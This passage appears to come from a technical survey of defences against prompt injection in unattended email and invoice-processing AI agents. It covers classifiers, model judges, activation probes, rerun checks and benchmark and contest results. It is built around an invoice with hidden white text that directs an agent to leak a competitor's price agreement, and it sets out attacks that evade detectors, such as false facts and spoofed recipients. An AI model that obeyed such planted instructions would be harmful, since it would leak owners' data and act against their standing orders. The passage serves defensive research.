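Li and Liu trained their own classifier on 61,089 harmless and 15,666 malicious samples, including some they generated in 17 underrepresented formats such as email. They then tested it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had another model write 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of the flagged tokens, added these to the data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. This addresses false alarms over single words, but it gives the classifier no information about what the owner wants the agent to do.

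Prompt Guard 2 and InjecGuard can also read at most 512 tokens at once, perhaps a page of text. Meta recommends splitting longer messages into segments and scanning them in parallel. An owner who checks only the first segment of a long email thread could miss an injected request below the signature.

### A language model as judge

Most classifiers don't receive the owner's task, but a general language model can be given both the task and the message and judge whether the message fits the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gave a model the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) asked a model for a short reason and the probability that a message was trying to override instructions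 or make unauthorised use of the email tools. In *PromptArmor* (2025), the model also identifies the injected passage, and software removes it before the agent reads the rest.

A judge is more likely to catch the requests in the pallet invoice than any method so far. If its instructions state that the agent creates payment tasks and forwards invoices to the managers who ordered the goods, sending a price agreement to an auditor falls outside that description. The judge could flag the visible request as well as the white one. But suppliers also make many legitimate requests outside that description, such as a change of delivery contact, and a strict judge would flag those too. If the owner tells the agent to handle whatever suppliers ask, the judge has nothing to compare the request with.

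Screening messages with a language model costs little. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), about 70,500 calls to a large open model cost an estimated $122 at September 2026 prices, or about 0.17 cents each. The calls averaged about 7,600 tokens, far more than a typical invoice email. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of a simple judge prompt at about 0.3 cents with commercial models. Neither study judged email, but at these rates screening the wholesaler's 10,000 messages would cost roughly $17 to $30 a month.

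A judge is also slower than a classifier. InjecGuard takes about 15 milliseconds, whereas the judges in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) took between 1.5 and 6 seconds per prompt. That delay can annoy someone in a conversation, but it matters less in an unattended pipeline, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

The more serious weakness is that the judge has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can address it directly. Filar and Luthra, of Sublime Security, report that the injections they see most often in real mail are meant to convince an AI scanner that the message is harmless. Their company's scanner splits each email into fields and marks those an outsider controls, such as the subject and body, as untrusted. The company instructs the scanner to treat these fields as evidence and never as commands. Such labels help, but role-marker experiments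 by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model may treat them only as cues. Filar and Luthra accept that no model is completely safe from injection.

Limiting what the scanner can do is more dependable. Sublime gives its scanner only read-only tools, so a misled scanner can return a wrong verdict but can't send mail. The scanner can also return "unknown" when its confidence is low, which passes the message to a human analyst. A pipeline without human review could also use the "unknown" verdict if its owner has decided where those messages go.

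### A test with a known answer

Known-answer detection makes use of the very weakness that attackers exploit. The screen gives a separate model a small task together with the message and checks whether the model completes it. If it doesn't, something in the message has probably taken over. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, ask the model to repeat a random seven-character key once and ignore the text that follows. Let *k* be the key, *s* the instruction that contains it, *x* the message and *g* the test model. The message counts as contaminated if

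k ∉ g(s ‖ x),

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. In other words, the screen flags the message if the key is missing from the model's output.

An ordinary model isn't ideal for this, because it may repeat the key correctly despite a planted instruction. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) had already found that the test misses planted text that fails to override the small task. Liu and colleagues therefore train the test model to be easier to mislead. The training alternates between two steps. In the first, an algorithm searches for planted text that would fool the agent's model while letting the test model repeat the key. In the second, they adjust the test model to minimise

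−L<sub>attack</sub> + βL<sub>clean</sub>.

L measures how far the model's output is from the key. The first term averages L over contaminated messages, the second averages it over clean ones, and β sets the balance between them. The resulting model should fail to repeat the key when a message contains a planted instruction and repeat it otherwise.

Such a model might well fail to repeat the key when it reads the pallet invoice, since the hidden request is an instruction. But the invoice's requests to pay within thirty days and confirm receipt are instructions too. Liu and colleagues tested the method on standard language datasets for tasks such as grammar correction, spam detection and summarisation, so their results don't show how well it handles business mail full of legitimate requests. They also found it less effective when the attacker wants the same kind of task that the application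 already performs. A false invoice sent to an agent that processes invoices is close to that case.

The known-answer test also has a structural weakness. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that an adaptive attacker who expects the test can get past it, even when the model has had this special training. The test is therefore most useful against attackers who don't expect it.

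### Passing on only the fields the task needs

Field parsing screens a message without having to classify it as safe or malicious. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the model specify, before it receives a tool's result, what data it expects, what format the data should have, and what limits the values must obey. The model then extracts only that data, and the agent never receives the rest. For the pallet invoice, the fields might be the supplier number, order number, amount and due date. A request for a price agreement doesn't belong in any of these fields, regardless of its text colour or how politely it is worded.

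Yu and colleagues apply this to tool results. In a triggered pipeline, the owner would also need to parse the payload that starts the agent.

The parser still reads the whole message and can be misled. The protection is much stronger if ordinary software restricts what the parser can pass on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) divides the work between a quarantined agent that reads untrusted text and a privileged one that chooses actions. Values of certain data types can pass between them, but free text can't. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to web pages, allowing only yes or no, whole numbers, decimals, dates and choices from a fixed list. A misled parser could still return the wrong amount, but it couldn't pass on an instruction such as "forward the price agreement" as a date.

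A check on format alone is weaker, because an attacker's email address has the same format as any other. The wholesaler should therefore take the manager's address from its own directory and the bank details from its supplier records, never from the message. Even then, an invoice for pallets that never arrived can have valid fields, and only a comparison with orders and deliveries would catch it.

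The method suits invoices better than help-desk tickets, because the agent usually needs to read a ticket's free-text description. In the web-page experiments, free text could pass only with the user's approval, and an unattended pipeline has no user to ask. Yu and colleagues recognise the same difficulty with email summaries, and add a separate check on whether the text triggers a tool call.

The accounts-payable agent also has to forward the invoice to a manager. Software can attach the original without the agent reading it, but the white text would then be in the manager's mailbox too. If the manager uses an assistant such as Copilot, the assistant might retrieve that text while answering an unrelated question, as happened in EchoLeak. Forwarding an image of the visible page would remove most hidden text, but perhaps not all, since Murray found that OCR software could read near-white letters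 on a white background that people would miss.

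## How can the agent's behaviour show that it is following a planted instruction?

When a planted instruction gets past every screen, the agent's next steps can still reveal it. The auditor's request in the pallet invoice reads like ordinary business mail, but processing an invoice doesn't normally involve sending another supplier's price agreement to an outside address. A detector can examine the proposed tool call before the surrounding software runs it, while it can still be stopped. Some detectors check earlier, examining the model's internal activity as it reads the message.

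### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the figures in this section come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated tasks in four environments: an office suite with email and a calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security tests. In every test, the attacker's instruction is in data that the agent reads while doing the user's task.

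Ordinary code then checks the result, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this because an injection might mislead it too. Besides the attack success rate, the benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and how many it completes under attack without also doing what the attacker wants. A defence that ends the run when it detects an attack usually fails the last measure, even though it protects the owner.

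Each AgentDojo task starts with a user's request, and the attack arrives later in a tool's result. When an incoming message triggers the agent, nobody types a request, so the owner has to treat the agent's standing instructions as the request and the message as outside text.

### Signals inside the model

As a language model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, record the activations at the last token twice, once when the model has read only the user's task and once when it has read the task and the outside text together. If *h* stands for the activations at a given layer, the detector works with the difference

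Δ = h(task and text) − h(task).

A simple classifier trained on many such differences learns to separate clean text from text that contains an inserted task. It doesn't need a list of every task users might set, because its input is the change from the starting point.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The best classifier for each reached an AUC of at least 0.99, which means a randomly chosen poisoned text scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 99 percent of the time. Although trained only on harmless inserted tasks, such as trivia questions, the classifiers also recognised malicious ones. On a harder private collection that included synthetic emails and very long documents, the AUC was 0.934 and rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Meta's early Prompt Guard classifier reached 0.728 on the same collection.

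The signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the inserted task. It therefore shows that the model has registered an instruction, not that the agent is following it. The experiments also used questions about passages of text rather than an agent with tools, so they don't show how many harmful actions the method would prevent or how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt.

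The method takes little compute, because the model only has to process the input twice and doesn't generate any text. The main obstacle is getting the activations, which exist on the computer that runs the model. An owner who runs an open model can collect them, but one who rents a commercial model would depend on the provider, and providers generally return only the model's output. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a separate, smaller model for detection. However, its activations would show which text the smaller model treats as an instruction, and the agent's model may treat different text as one.

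*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) applies this kind of classifier, known as a probe, to agents that make several tool calls. When the probe raises an alarm, the system inserts a passage of reasoning before the agent continues. The added reasoning is meant to prevent unsafe calls, which a model may make even when its hidden states encode the risk.

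*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that basic statistics about the conversation, mostly the position within it, were alone enough to detect injections with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98. Probes for AI agents had reached 0.93 to 0.98. The standard tests compare the moment of injection with other moments in the same attacked runs, so a probe can score well just by learning when injections tend to arrive. That wouldn't help in a triggered pipeline, where every message arrives at the start. An owner should test a probe on clean and poisoned messages of similar length that enter the run at the same point.

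### Running the step again

An owner without access to activations can still run the model again on altered input and compare the tool calls it proposes. The software doesn't execute the calls from these extra runs. Three defences use this idea but differ in what they alter.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, take away the user's request. The agent first proposes its next calls as usual. The same model then receives the tool results with a neutral prompt in place of the request, such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." If it makes much the same call without knowing the task, the call probably came from the outside text. MELON turns a description of each call into a vector φ and raises an alarm when

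cos(φ(c), φ(m)) > 0.8

for any proposed call *c* and any call *m* from the masked runs so far. It keeps the earlier masked calls because an agent may finish the user's task before turning to the attacker's, while the masked run goes straight to the attacker's. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the body.

A simpler detector could raise an alarm whenever the text triggers any tool call, as the check by Yu and colleagues does. Zhu and colleagues rejected this option because many planted instructions fail to change the behaviour of an agent that has a real task, and stopping those runs would interrupt useful work needlessly. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73 percent needed no tool call because they worked through the agent's written answer, for example by recommending an expensive purchase.

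AttriGuard keeps the request and weakens the outside text instead. He and colleagues define the control effect of the text on a call *c* as

CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H<sub>0</sub>),

where H is the agent's full input and H<sub>0</sub> is the same input with the text reduced to facts that don't steer the agent. A large value means that the text is driving the call. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by checking whether the call appears again when the text is weaker.

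A second language model weakens the text by rewriting structured data as plain sentences and turning commands into reports, so that "send the agreement" becomes "the text states that the agreement should be sent". A stricter setting also tones down the reasons in the text. The rerun keeps the agent's earlier actions the same, which prevents small random differences from building up over many steps. AttriGuard then blocks a call if the rerun doesn't use that tool, and allows it if both the tool and the arguments match. When only the tool matches, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's task. A blocked call returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues.

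The amount of weakening makes a large difference. With GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2 percent of attacks succeeded when He and colleagues rewrote only the structured data, and none succeeded when they also turned commands into reports. Giving the agent only the weakened text stopped every attack too, but the agent completed 61.8 percent of clean tasks instead of 70.6 percent, probably because the rewriting loses details that the tasks need.

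Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, alter both the request and the text. A fixed probe prompt tells the model to quote any passage that tries to control the agent and to state the action it calls for. Software deletes the quoted passages to produce a cleaned text. This gives up to four runs each time a tool returns something:

| | Original text | Cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Run 1 | Run 2 |
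| Probe prompt | Run 3 | Run 4 |

Let *a* be the action the agent is about to take, *m* the action that the probe prompt produced, and p<sub>i</sub> the share of repetitions of run *i* in which an action appears. The main test raises an alarm if

p<sub>1</sub>(a) − p<sub>2</sub>(a) > 0 and p<sub>3</sub>(m) − p<sub>4</sub>(m) > 0.

Both the agent's action and the action found by the probe have to disappear when the suspicious passage is removed, even though the request is still there. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once, so every share is 0 or 1. They also track how the results change over three consecutive tool results, and remember actions from the probe in case the agent takes them later.

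After an alarm, AgentSentry lets the agent continue from the cleaned text instead of ending the run. In one experiment on office tasks with the model Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 92 percent of tasks under attack this way, compared with 55 percent when the same detector ended the run at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

### The pallet invoice, run again

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has read the invoice with the white text and found the purchase order. It proposes to create the payment task, forward the invoice to the manager, and search the supplier files for the competing supplier's price agreement. That search is the first step of the theft, so stopping it prevents the leak. The table shows the likely results of the reruns.

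| Proposed call | Request masked | Message weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Create the payment task | May appear, since the invoice asks for payment | Appears |
| Forward the invoice to the manager | Does not appear | Appears |
| Search for the price agreement | Appears | Does not appear |

MELON treats a call that appears in the masked run as suspicious, so it would catch the search. It might also stop the payment task, because an invoice is itself a request to pay. AttriGuard would block the search and allow the other two calls, which the owner's standing instructions support. AgentSentry would delete the white sentence, find that the search no longer appeared, and finish processing the invoice.

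None of these tests depends on how the message looks, so they could also catch the auditor's request in plain black text. But that request comes with a plausible reason, and AttriGuard may need its stricter setting to keep the reason from persuading the agent.

### What the reruns achieved

Each row below gives percentages from the paper that introduced the defence, averaged over the attacks that paper used. The figure before each arrow is for the undefended agent, and the figure after it is for the defended one.

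| Defence and model | Attack success | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1 → 0.2 | 80.4 → 68.0 | 69.1 → 58.8 |
| MELON, o3-mini | 15.8 → 1.0 | 57.7 → 50.5 | 46.5 → 36.3 |
| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 → 1.3 | 74.9 → 63.9 | 54.7 → 46.3 |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 0 | 57.6 → 67.4 | 42.7 → 52.3 |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 → 0 | 59.8 → 54.4 | 47.7 → 48.0 |
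| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26.2 → 0 | 78.4 → 76.3 | 50.4 → 74.1 |
| AgentSentry, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9 → 0 | 72.2 → 75.3 | 40.2 → 71.7 |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2 → 0 | 85.6 → 80.4 | 57.7 → 82.5 |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the papers used different attacks and different versions of AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues used a later release with 949 tests, and He and colleagues removed some tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran AttriGuard themselves, 1.5 to 7.3 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, instead of none. All of these models are also well behind today's best.

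Rerunning steps roughly doubles the agent's model use. MELON needs about twice as many model calls. With Llama, AttriGuard about doubled the number of tokens the agent used, and the average run took 41 seconds instead of 14. AgentSentry raised the average number of model calls with Qwen3-Max from 4.5 to 9.6 on attacked office tasks, and from 4.5 to 8.0 on clean tasks. A half-minute delay is acceptable when processing an invoice, so the price of the extra calls is likely to matter more.

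He et al. tested the AttriGuard defence against an automated attacker built with knowledge of the defence. The attacker could try up to 200 versions of each attack in 61 tests, and it succeeded in 6.6 percent of tests with Gemini and 9.8 percent with Llama. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. A mild hint that more information was available there was enough, because visiting a website could plausibly help with the user's task.

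Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry against 19 attacks that they had designed to evade it, all of which worked on an undefended agent. Two succeeded. Both stated a false recipient as fact, so there was no command to delete and the cleaned text was the same as the original. In a separate set of longer tasks, where the planted instruction took effect only after several steps, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

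### Comparing the call with the task

A more direct check compares the proposed call with the task. In *The Task Shield* (2024), a language model extracts the instructions the agent encounters and scores whether each one contributes to the user's goals. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on the same three models as AgentSentry. It reduced attack success from 26.2 to 4.9 percent with GPT-4o, from 38.9 to 6.7 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 33.2 to 5.7 percent with Qwen3-Max. When there was no attack, task completion fell by 3 to 9 percentage points. *The Task Shield* itself reports tests on only one benchmark and one model family because the extra model queries were expensive.

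Such a check must define what belongs to the task. *ActGuard* (2026) instructs its auditing model to flag extra work that the user's request doesn't require, disclosure to an unauthorised recipient, and text that impersonates someone in authority. It also instructs the model not to flag normal steps, such as emailing a finished form to the stated submission address. An auditor with these instructions should flag the search for a price agreement. The exception for normal steps is harder to apply safely, because an attacker can also state a submission address.

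AttriGuard's judge receives only the user's task, the proposed call and the matching calls from the rerun, so it is less exposed to the attacker's wording than a judge that reads the whole message. The AttriGuard paper suggests that this narrow view helped it resist attackers who tried to instruct the defence itself. Some of the attacker's text can still reach the judge through the call's arguments, for example in the body of an outgoing email.

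For a task as regular as paying invoices, a fixed rule can make part of the comparison without a model. For each invoice, the wholesaler's agent should create one payment task and forward one document, the invoice itself. A second forward or a different attachment doesn't fit the task, whatever the message contains. However, someone has to write the rule, and it can't cover work that varies from one message to the next.

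### Checking where an argument came from

A call can fit the task and still contain a value that the attacker chose. Suppose the invoice states as fact that the pallets' buyer has moved to another department and gives a new address for the manager. The agent makes its usual three calls but sends the invoice to the attacker. The same method can put new bank details into a payment task, with much worse results.

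*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 test tasks in which the attacker replaces a correct value with another of the same type, so a check that looks only at format doesn't catch the change.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) proposes a better test, which accepts each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. By that test, the manager's address and the bank details must come from the wholesaler's own records, while an invoice can set the amount, up to what the purchase order allows. The paper presents this as a direction for future defences, not a finished defence, so there is no attack success rate to compare with the others.

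A simple version would flag any recipient who appears in the message but not in the owner's records. This would catch the forward to the false auditor. Flagging any address that isn't in the records, whether or not it appears in the message, works better because an attacker can spell out an address in words or split it into pieces for the agent to join. The address the agent uses would then appear nowhere in the message as written. The comparison needs no extra model calls, but it will flag every new supplier and every real change of address.

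Free text is harder to trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track what influences an agent, notes that an ordinary log may show that the agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient or body came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same problem for any monitor that sees only tool inputs and outputs. The model can turn untrusted text into a trustworthy-looking tool argument without leaving a visible link between the two. Whether a monitor can trace that link without access to the model's internals is an open question. Checking a recipient against a directory avoids the problem because the check doesn't depend on how the model chose the recipient.

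### When the task is to do what the message asks

Most of these methods assume that the owner's instructions determine the right action and that outside text only supplies details. For many unattended agents, outside text also determines the action. A help-desk agent, for example, resets a password because a ticket asks for it, so the legitimate tool call depends on outside text as much as a malicious one would.

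*IBBench-Light* (2026) reduces the problem to one email that contains a reference code and a short procedure. The assistant should apply the procedure if the user asks it to, but not if the user only asks for the code. The email is identical in both cases, so the presence of a command doesn't show whether the message is an attack. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a detector also has to judge whether the resulting action serves an authorised objective.

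How hard it is to detect a planted instruction from the agent's behaviour depends on how much the owner's task leaves open. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks into three levels. A fully specified task names the action and all its details, such as an address change that gives the new address. A task with open parameters names the action but takes some details from outside text, such as paying the bill in a file. A task with an open action leaves everything to the outside text, such as completing a to-do list on a web page. The defences it tested became less effective as tasks left more open.

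The wholesaler's current instructions specify the payment task and the forwarding step, and leave open only parameters such as the amount, which the agent takes from the invoice. An instruction like "Deal with whatever suppliers ask" would also leave open which action the agent takes.

AgentDojo has few tasks of this last kind, so its results probably overstate how well the rerun methods would work in such a pipeline. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 clean tasks, all of which required the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues describe these as real security risks rather than errors. That is fair for a to-do list on an unknown website, but a help desk receives such tasks all day, and MELON could stop most of its legitimate work. Another study, by He and colleagues, excluded such tasks, which made up four of its 96.

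*AgentDyn* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for rarely including helpful instructions in outside data. In real use, most instructions in outside data are harmless, like a prompt to log in before paying. A defence that makes the agent stick to its first plan can look secure on these benchmarks but fail when a task requires the agent to change that plan.

Activation probes of the kind described above work poorly at a help desk because they detect instructions in the data, and nearly every ticket contains one. AttriGuard blocks a legitimate call if the weakened ticket no longer prompts the agent to reset the password, and it lets a malicious call through if the standing task is broad enough to support any request. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't verify whether content is genuine once the owner has delegated the decision to that content.

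AgentSentry is somewhat better suited, because its probe prompt doesn't count an ordinary procedure as an attempt at control just because it mentions an action. It intervened in 2 to 5 percent of clean AgentDojo tasks, compared with MELON's 9 percent in its own tests. AgentSentry is weak against false facts, which an attacker would use against an agent that accepts requests by design.

Consistency and argument checks work best, provided the owner replaces "do what the message asks" with a list of requests that the agent may carry out and who may make them. For example, people could file a ticket to reset their own password, but not anyone else's. Software can check whether the account in the proposed call matches the account that filed the ticket, even though the request to reset a password came from the ticket itself. The owner can also enforce such limits as fixed permissions, which apply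 whether or not a detector raises an alarm.

*Beyond Instruction Override* supports this focus on authority. It contains 90 cases in which planted text tampers with the task in progress, for example by changing a decision rule or the agent's understanding of the current situation. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded more often than attacks that gave the agent a new objective. A ticket that tampers with the task might claim that managers no longer need to approve password resets. The claim reads like ordinary information, but the person who filed the ticket has no authority to change that rule.

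Even a careful list misses some attacks. If an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox and asks for that supplier's account statement, the request is on the list, the sender has the authority to make it, and the statement goes to the address in the records. The agent would behave the same way if the supplier had sent the email.

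## How accurate are the detectors when tested?

Detectors catch most planted instructions when the test attacks resemble those in their training data. They do much worse when the attacks come from a later period or another source, and some flag a large share of harmless messages. The best evidence for email comes from a public contest in which people wrote the attacks, knew which defences they faced and could try again after each failure.

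### Microsoft's email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built around a simulated assistant that answers questions about a mailbox. A participant wrote one email, which the organisers placed in the mailbox. A simulated user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of the latest messages. The participant succeeded if the assistant sent a specified one-word email to a specified address. At the hardest of the four levels, the assistant had to send a profit forecast from another message instead.

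Participants couldn't see the assistant's answer or the exact name of its mail tool. After each attempt, the website showed them whether the email had reached the model, whether a defence had detected it, and whether the assistant had called the tool with the right recipient and text. Failed attempts carried no penalty. An attacker who writes to a real company rarely gets such detailed feedback, although Zenity's replica agent revealed a lot in its replies.

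The contest used three detectors: Prompt Shield, a Microsoft text classifier; TaskTracker, the activation-based detector from *Get my drift?*; and a language model acting as judge. A fourth defence, spotlighting, marks the outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. At some levels, participants had to get past all the defences at once. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both small models that are much less capable than today's best.

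The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and the second from March to April 2025. Between the phases, the organisers updated the classifier, gave TaskTracker newer models, rewrote the judge's prompt and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Hashmi and colleagues later cleaned the data and measured how far the submissions got.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
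| Reached the model | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| Escaped detection | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Made the assistant call the mail tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Achieved the full goal | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The tool calls in the fourth row include those from emails that a defence had detected. To achieve the full goal, an email had to escape detection and produce a call with the right recipient and text.

Teams made many attempts, so a determined attacker's chance of eventually succeeding was higher than the success rate of below 1 percent per attempt. Of the teams that tried the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60 percent eventually beat the text classifier, 44 percent beat TaskTracker and 32 percent beat the judge. About 17 percent beat all the defences together.

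Emails that escaped detection were also less effective. In the first phase, about 19 percent of detected emails made the assistant call the mail tool, compared with 4 percent of undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading a detector and steering the assistant. Some of the gap probably arose because participants also sent harmless emails to find out what a defence would flag.

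The contest was easier for the defences in one respect than a working mailbox would be. The simulated user only ever asked for information, so any email the assistant sent was unauthorised. The accounts-payable agent routinely forwards documents, so a detector there has to distinguish unauthorised forwards from legitimate ones.

### What each detector caught

After the contest, the organisers reran the detectors on the emails that had made the assistant call the tool (25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second). The table shows each detector's recall.

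| Detector | Phase 1 attacks | Phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The first row shows fairly directly how adaptive attackers affect a detector. The classifier stayed the same, the attackers had another round to improve, and recall fell by 18 percentage points. The judge's recall fell by only 3 points. TaskTracker's recall rose, so attacks that get past a text classifier don't necessarily get past a detector that uses the model's activations.

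Many successful attack emails read like ordinary work messages, which helps explain the classifier's low recall. In one, a friend called Nate asks again for a confirmation email, says the boss is shouting at him and offers pizza and beer as thanks. AgentDojo's attacks follow a few templates, and a simple text classifier was enough to reduce their success rate to 8 percent.

To measure false alarms, the organisers ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from Enron, a failed American energy company. The text classifier flagged none of them. The judge flagged 5.0 percent, and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0 and 5.7 percent. Combining the defences, so that an alarm from any one counted, raised the rate to 10.0 percent.

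Suppose the wholesaler received 10,000 messages a month, 100 of them attacks, and the detectors performed as they did in these tests. The text classifier would miss 40 to 58 of the attacks and raise almost no false alarms. The judge would miss between one and four attacks and raise about 495 false alarms. The full stack would miss perhaps one attack and raise about 990 false alarms. Adding the classifier to the judge looks worthwhile, since doing so raised recall on the first-phase attacks from 99.4 to 99.6 percent and the classifier flagged none of the Enron emails.

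These projections are rough because the organisers may have used slightly different thresholds in the recall and Enron tests, and the Enron emails are more than twenty years old. An owner could measure the false positive rate better by running the detector on the company's own past mail, which doesn't require any attacks.

The detectors also differed in how many attempts it took to get past them. Among teams that eventually succeeded, the first success took an average of 89 submissions against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge, though individual teams varied widely. An attacker who has to send hundreds of emails to one mailbox risks being noticed if someone monitors how many arrive.

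In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini, but the organisers had changed so much at once that they couldn't tell which change was responsible. With Phi-3 and a long input, spotlighting stopped almost every attack, but the organisers suspect that the model couldn't process the marked text properly. An owner should therefore also test the agent on ordinary work.

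### Testing on later attacks

Hashmi, Patel and Yin used the contest data to ask whether a detector trained on one phase would work in the next. They report most of their results as F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches nothing scores 0. The invented detector from the first section, with 48 percent precision and 90 percent recall, has an F1 of 0.62. Like precision, F1 depends on the share of attacks, and it would drop to about 0.15 with 10 attacks instead of 100. So F1 scores from tests with different shares of attacks can't be compared directly.

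Hashmi and colleagues trained simple text models to predict how far each submission would get. In one test they split the submissions at random into training and test sets. In the other they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, which is closer to how an owner would use a detector.

| What the model predicts | F1, random split | F1, later phase |
|---|---|---|
| The email escapes detection | 0.821 | 0.457 |
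| The assistant calls the mail tool | 0.527 | 0.077 |
| The attack achieves its full goal | 0.167 | 0.000 |
| After a tool call, the recipient is the attacker's | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| After a tool call, the text is the attacker's | 0.874 | 0.814 |

A random split can put near-copies of one team's email in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognising them. Testing on the second phase removes most of that advantage. F1 for predicting tool calls then reached only 0.137, even when the researchers chose the best threshold for that phase in hindsight. Flagging every email would have scored 0.119, since 6.31 percent of that phase's submissions led to a tool call.

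The model still scored 0.939 when predicting whether a tool call had the attacker's recipient, and Hashmi and colleagues conclude that a pipeline should check a tool call's arguments separately from the incoming text. This is sensible, but the score is weaker support for it than it looks. By the organisers' counts, about 84 percent of first-phase tool calls had the attacker's recipient, so a model that always predicted this would have scored about 0.91. In the later phase, the model's AUC was 0.625, where 0.5 is chance.

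The model reads the attacker's email and estimates whether a resulting call would go where the attacker wanted, but it never checks an address. Comparing the recipient with the wholesaler's own directory is a different method, which needs no training data and can't go out of date in the same way.

### Harmless messages that look like attacks

NotInject contains 339 harmless texts that Li and Liu wrote for *InjecGuard*, using words that detectors tend to associate with attacks. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on the contest data and on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, web pages, tables and code. The detector wrongly flagged 65.2 percent of NotInject. After they added some NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged 0.6 percent of the remaining texts, and its F1 on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730.

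Raising the threshold of an already trained detector worked much worse. A detector trained on the contest emails caught only 36.9 percent of BIPIA's attacks once its threshold was high enough to bring false alarms on NotInject down to about 5 percent. Harmless texts and attacks received similar scores, so no threshold separated them well.

Li and Liu made every text difficult on purpose, so the 65.2 percent doesn't predict results on normal mail. The 0.6 percent is probably too optimistic for a real mailbox, because the training and test examples came from the same small collection. An owner who retrains a detector would do better to use the company's own difficult messages, such as cancelled orders and corrected invoices, and set some aside for testing.

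When Hashmi and colleagues examined a sample of the false alarms, 30 percent were harmless technical instructions and 26 percent were discussions of security or software platforms. A help desk would have the most trouble, because its tickets routinely contain both.

### Published detectors and a model judge

Hashmi and colleagues then built a larger framework that calculates one risk score from a score for the text, the predictions about how far an attack would get, fixed rules, and a check for actions requested in the email but not by the user. They set a lenient threshold for sending messages to a reviewer and a strict one for blocking actions.

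With strict thresholds, the framework averaged an F1 of 0.406 on five benchmarks. The best of five published text classifiers, the second version of ProtectAI's, averaged 0.216. The comparison favours the framework, because its developers trained it on some of the same kinds of data and used the published classifiers unmodified. An F1 of 0.406 is low for a detector that would decide whether to block an action.

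Nvidia's set of 1,272 attacks planted in tool results covers nine subject areas. None of the published classifiers caught any of these attacks at its strict threshold. The table compares the framework with GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each text without special training.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | Recall on Nvidia's attacks | F1 on BIPIA | F1 on contest emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, lenient | 27.73% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.665 |
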